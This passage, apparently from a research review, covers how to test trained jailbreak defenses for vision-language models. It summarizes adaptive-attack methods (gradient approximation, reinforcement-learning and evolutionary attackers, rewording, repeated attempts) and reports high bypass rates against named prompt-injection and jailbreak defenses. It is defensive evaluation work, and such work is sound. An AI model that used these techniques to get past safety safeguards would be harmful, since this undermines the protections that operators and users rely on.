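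Resistance to transferred images is much weaker evidence of robustness when the defended model's weights are public, because attackers can then optimize against the model itself. They can also use any image that a transfer attack would produce, so a perfect white-box attack would always do at least as well. Real searches are imperfect, so transferred images are useful even to developers who have run white-box tests. If an image from the undefended model succeeds where direct optimization failed, the white-box attack was too weak, and its low success rate is little evidence that the defense works. Testing ADPO and SafeMLLM on images made with weight noise on the undefended LLaVA would provide this kind of check and take little compute.

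## Recurring gaps in how the defenses were tested

Researchers who defended image classifiers made most of the same testing mistakes before anyone trained a VLM to refuse. Papers from 2018, 2019 and 2020 described what a convincing test requires, but a 2025 study of text-only language models found that many newer defenses had never been tested that way. Tests of trained VLM defenses have similar gaps. For example, some reuse old attack images, and some don't measure how many harmless requests the defended model refuses.

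### The standard from image classifiers

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defenses that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted that year. The developers of all nine claimed robustness against an attacker who has the model's weights. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient useless to an attacker, but adversarial images that fooled the model still existed. The paper's attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partially, within the perturbation limits that the developers had set.

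Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the image reaches the classifier. A change of 0.001 almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the image. One of the new attacks runs the image through the rounding step as usual, but calculates the gradient as if that step had left the image unchanged. The rounded image is close to the original, so this gradient is roughly right, and that is enough for the attack to work over many steps.

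Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that an attack is failing for this reason: (1) a one-step attack does better than an iterative one, (2) a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, (3) random sampling finds adversarial images that the gradient search missed, (4) a larger perturbation budget doesn't raise the success rate, and (5) an attack with no limit on perturbation size still fails on some images. The first four are contradictions, because the stronger attacker could have done whatever the weaker one did. The fourth sign appears in Malik and colleagues' jailbreak tests, where LLaVA with the original CLIP gave fewer toxic answers at a budget of 64/255 than at 16/255.

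The two defenses without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' classifier still got 47% of small photographs right at a perturbation size of about 8/255, and the new attacks did not invalidate their claims about it.

A year later, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) turned this experience into a checklist. It begins with the threat model, a precise statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker should always know how the defense works. Developers should attack the whole defense with methods adapted to it, including some that they didn't use in training and some that need no gradient. They should also try adversarial images made to fool a similar model. To check that an attack has run long enough, they can double the number of steps and see whether it succeeds more often. They should plot the attack's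 success rate against the perturbation budget, report the model's accuracy without an attack, and release the code and the trained model.

Developers who follow the checklist also combine attack results image by image, counting the defense as broken on an image if any attack succeeds. If one attack succeeds on 10% of the images and another succeeds on a different 10%, a table of averages lists 10% for each, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 20%.

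Carlini and colleagues warned that a useless defense could satisfy every item on the list. They also held that an attacker who exceeds the limits in the threat model may learn something important but hasn't refuted the developers' claim. By this rule, ImgJP's success against VLGuard shows a limit of the defense but doesn't refute its developers' claim, because the attack required the model's weights.

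By 2020 nearly all new defenses came with an adaptive test, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) attacked thirteen defenses from leading conferences and brought the accuracy of every one well below what its developers had claimed.

One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 50.0% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40, but the loss still fluctuated without reliably improving. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random nearby images at each step, and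 accuracy fell to 0.16%, which is worse than adversarial training alone would have done.

The developers of these thirteen defenses had mostly made their adaptive attacks too complicated or borrowed them from work on other defenses. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were simpler and used known techniques, but no single attack would have broken all thirteen. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive testing, because someone has to work out how each defense might fail.

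### "The Attacker Moves Second"

Nasr and colleagues applied this approach to twelve defenses for text-only language models in October 2025 and published the study at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Some of the defenses address jailbreaks, and others address prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in text that an assistant will read, such as an email. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero after testing with stored attacks or with generic attacks that used little computation.

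The researchers used four kinds of attacker. The first used gradients to choose words. The second was a language model that proposed an attack, received the target's answer and a score, and tried again, while reinforcement learning updated its weights. The third was an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes. For each defense, the researchers chose the attackers they thought most likely to succeed.

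| Type of defense | Defense | Success of the adaptive automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

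The benchmarks differ, so the table can't rank the defenses, but the researchers checked all the attacks by hand to make sure that none merely exploited the scoring. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues similarly bypassed all eight defenses they tested, with success rates above 50%.

MetaSecAlign's training made attacks harder but did not prevent them. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to ignore injected instructions and reported a 2% success rate for stored attacks. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the training reduced the success rate of a stored attack from 35% to 5%, but that of the search attack only from 100% to 96%. The median number of queries before the first success rose from 14 to 37, which may discourage a casual attacker but not one who can automate the queries.

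Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with the history of image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed to generalize. They conclude that only training that continually searches for new worst-case inputs has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack it searched over. The same distinction separates VLGuard, which trains on fixed images, from FARE, ADPO and SafeMLLM, which run an attack during training.

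### What carries over to VLMs

None of the twelve defenses was a trained defense for a VLM, and the attacks changed only text, so their success rates don't predict how ADPO or a robust encoder would do against new images. For VLM defenses too, though, a near-zero success rate for stored attacks is very weak evidence that adaptive ones will fail. The text attack methods also apply to VLMs, because a VLM reads text and an attacker can reword a request whatever image comes with it.

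White-box testing is easier with images than with text. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on text so unreliable that they generally recommend other methods, whereas projected gradient descent (PGD) works well on pixels. A developer can therefore run a strong image attack on a VLM without recruiting hundreds of people to attack it, although the attack must still be adapted to the defense.

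In other respects, VLMs are harder to test than classifiers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that research on classifiers limited the allowed inputs and defined success clearly. A jailbreak can use any input, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. One of the five warning signs is also less informative for jailbreaks, because an attack with no perturbation budget can fail even if it works properly.

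### Attacks that are too weak or too narrow

Some tests of VLM defenses reuse stored attack images. Defense training changes which images work, so stored images can fail where new ones would succeed, as the two ImgJP tests of VLGuard suggest. Tramèr and colleagues found that even the best transferred attacks on classifiers typically succeed less than half the time. They reasoned that such attacks usually can't disprove a claim that a model withstands half of all attacks, even if the model is fragile.

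Other tests compute new images but use an optimizer that is too weak for the model. In *Seeing No Evil* (2026), three image attacks on the VLM Qwen-VL succeeded in 4.2%, 68.8% and 94.4% of cases on the same benchmark. A developer who had safety-trained Qwen-VL and tested it only with BAP, the weakest of the three, might have credited the training with resistance that the model seemed to have already. On a second benchmark, BAP succeeded in 45.8% of cases on LLaVA-1.5 but only 1.7% on Qwen-VL, so an attack that works on one undefended model may be nearly useless on another. The gap between the three attacks is too large to ignore, even though the paper introduces the strongest one, whose creators had more reason to tune it than the other two.

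An attack can also optimize its loss well and still fail because the loss is a poor measure of success. Suppose an attack raises the probability of an agreeable opening to 99%, but the model refuses after that opening. The loss is about 0.01, close to its minimum, even though the attack failed. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, because even a perfect optimizer could minimize it without producing a successful attack. The image attack that Zou and colleagues ran on their circuit-breaker VLM has this weakness, since it optimized only the opening of the answer.

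Testing several attacks doesn't help much if they all belong to one family. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents a defense's resistance to APGD and MI-FGSM as further evidence of its robustness. Both attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, so the second result adds little to the first, and neither shows whether the defense resists text drawn in the image or a reworded question. In *Safety Mirage*, a change of wording alone raised the attack success rate against a VLGuard-trained model from 0.2% to 55.0%.

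Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) make a related criticism in *PDA*, that adversarial training leaves models vulnerable to types of perturbation that the training didn't include. They were promoting a rival defense that needs no training, but the criticism follows from adversarial training's min-max formula, which covers only the allowed set of perturbations.

### Test requests and judges

When developers take training and test requests from the same source, as ADPO's developers did with HarmBench, a model can do well by recognizing the benchmark's style. This can happen even if no request appears in both sets, which only rules out memorized answers.

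The underlying language model may add to the problem. Rando and colleagues (2025) note that companies rarely publish their models' training data, and that similar or identical text can appear in it many times. Developers who build on someone else's model therefore can't be sure that any public benchmark is new to it. Requests newly written by someone who hasn't seen the training set are a better test.

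A judge that counts phrases can mistake an apology for a refusal, as Guo and colleagues demonstrated with FigStep.

A classifier judge makes fewer such mistakes, but even a good one can distort low success rates. If p is the true rate, s the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

$$m = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 2% of answers are actually harmful, the judge reports 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the answers it flags are harmless. If training then halves the true rate to 1%, the judge reports 5.9%, so a real improvement looks trivial. Developers can measure how often the judge catches harmful answers and wrongly flags harmless ones by having people label a random sample, and can then calculate the true rate from the reported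 one.

The more serious problem arises when a defense and its judge make the same mistakes. Rando and colleagues describe the extreme case, a defense that runs the judge internally and blocks whatever the judge would flag. It gets a perfect score but lets through every harmful answer the judge misses. A trained defense comes close to this if its developers use the same judge to choose between versions and to score the final one.

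Attackers can also exploit the scoring. When Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to attack StruQ, the attacker learned to get a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the model likely to echo it. That score gave no information about the defense.

### Sample size and repeated attempts

Many of the VLM tests use one or two hundred requests. If an attack has a true success rate p and fails on all of 200 independent requests, the largest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

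$$(1-p)^{200} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 0.015$$

An attack that never succeeds in 200 tests could still have a true success rate as high as about 1.5%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a success. The limit applies only to the attack and the kind of request tested.

A success rate of 1.5% can understate the risk because attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

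| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1.5% | 14.0% | 77.9% | over 99.9% |

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A defense that had no failures in 200 tests could still fail against 78% of attackers who try 100 times.

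Real attempts aren't fully independent, so the average success rate per attempt isn't enough to predict how many requests an attacker can break by retrying. An average rate of 1% could mean that every request has a 1% chance at each attempt, or that one request in a hundred always works and the others never do. After 100 attempts at each request, the attacker has broken about 63% of them in the first case and 1% in the second. A test with one attempt per request gives the same figure in both cases, so developers have to repeat attempts to tell them apart.

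Repetition alone could defeat one of the defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke. It used random sampling inside the classifier, and its version for handwritten digits misread even an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same image until the classifier made a mistake. With a 5% error rate, 45 submissions give a 90% chance of at least one mistake. Chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness too, so repeating a refused request can work for the same reason.

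*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) reports attack success by number of attempts, but for language-model agents, not VLMs. In its 21 scenarios, a language-model attacker sees the defender's earlier replies, while the defender treats each message as a new conversation. Attacks succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases in the first round and in 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds.

The rise may have little to do with attackers adapting. A constant 1% chance of success per round would produce a cumulative success rate of 14% after 15 rounds, and a 1.4% chance would produce 19%. The 945 published transcripts work out to 315 for each of the three defenders, so a first-turn success rate of 1% means about three successes, which is too few to distinguish 1% from 1.4%. The benchmark is good evidence that single-attempt tests understate the risk, but weaker evidence that the attackers learned from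 the replies.

Overall attack success rates can also hide weak spots. Attacks had similar overall success rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Claude and 7% against GPT-5.4. For a VLM, breaking results down by type of request and type of image could reveal such weak spots.

### Unreported loss of usefulness

If developers publish only the attack success rate, readers can't see how much less useful the defense has made the model. Nasr and colleagues found that adding the filter PIGuard to Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered the search attack's success rate from 100% to 71%, but the share of ordinary tasks that the system completed fell from 74% to 39%. Trained defenses can also make a model less useful, as Confirm Labs found with circuit breakers.

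General ability scores don't measure mistaken refusals, so developers need to test with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and come in the same formats as the attacks. They should also consider how rare attacks are. If one request in a thousand is malicious and training raises the rate of mistaken refusals by five percentage points, the model refuses about 50 more harmless requests for every malicious one. That may be acceptable for a model that could help someone build a weapon, but probably not for one that describes photographs to blind users.

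### The cost of strong testing

Developers can object that meeting this standard takes a lot of resources and that the testing never ends. Few university groups could organize a competition with 500 participants. Tramèr and colleagues themselves say that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, and Carlini and colleagues ask developers to imagine an attacker who will spend as much time as necessary. A critic can always ask for one more attack, however many a defense has survived. Mathematical proofs would give developers a point at which to stop, but according to the 2019 checklist, they mostly work for networks designed around them and cover only the particular examples tested.

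Developers can name an attacker and a budget in advance, such as someone with the model's weights, one GPU and 100 attempts per request. The test ends when the budget runs out, and they can then report what the attacker achieved and whether the success rate was still rising. They don't have to claim that the defense is robust in general, which no amount of testing can prove.

The attacks also don't have to take much compute or effort. The reinforcement-learning attacker in Nasr and colleagues' study ran 32 sessions of five rounds for each request. For 200 requests, that comes to 32,000 answers, which a research group can manage with a seven-billion-parameter model. The study's search attack usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Several of the most informative attacks on trained defenses took less work than the defenses did, including the reworded questions in *Safety Mirage*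 and three simple changes to an attack on circuit breakers.

Attacking models trained against one VLM may also work on others. In *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026) train both an attacking model's weights and the written strategy it follows, using its success against VLMs as the reward. They report that the trained attacker works on new VLMs without retraining and remains effective against representative defenses. Running it unchanged isn't a full adaptive test, since the attacker hasn't been adapted to the new defense, but it gives small groups a stronger starting point than a set of stored images.

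Developers can make their defenses easier to test by releasing their models. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defenses as they did attacking them, so finished models could have saved them about five sixths of the work. A developer who lacks the resources for a strong test can still publish the defense with its weights, as long as the claims about it are modest.

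### A minimum test for a new defense

A new trained defense for VLMs should pass at least the following test before its developers call it robust. Most of its steps adapt the 2019 checklist to models with open-ended answers.

1. Before testing, the developers state what the attacker wants, which weights they have, how far they may change the image and how many attempts they get. They then fix the model's weights and train a control model on the same amount of harmless data, changing the same parts of the network.
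2. They collect at least 300 harmful requests from a source that they used neither for training nor for choosing between versions. With no successes in 300, the 95% limit is about 1%.
3. If the claim covers attackers with the weights, they compute a new image for each request on the final model. The objective covers the harmful answer beyond its opening words and also discourages refusal. They double the steps and add restarts until the success rate stops rising.
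4. They try images from the undefended model, made with noise in its weights, and a search that uses no gradients. If either often succeeds on requests where the white-box attack failed, they repair the white-box attack and run it again.
5. Someone who has read the method and the training data spends a fixed number of hours on attacks from a family that the training left out, such as rewording or splitting the image. This person keeps whatever works and tries it on all the requests.
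6. The developers report the share of requests broken by any of the attacks after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. People who don't know which model wrote an answer check all the apparent successes and a random sample of the failures.
7. They give both models harmless requests in every format that the attacks used, including some that sound dangerous, and report refusals and the quality of the answers.

To pass, the defense must let attackers succeed on clearly fewer requests than the control does, at each number of attempts and in every attack family the claim covers. It must also answer nearly as many harmless requests as the control. If it fails in one family, the developers can still make the claim for the others, provided they name the one where it failed.
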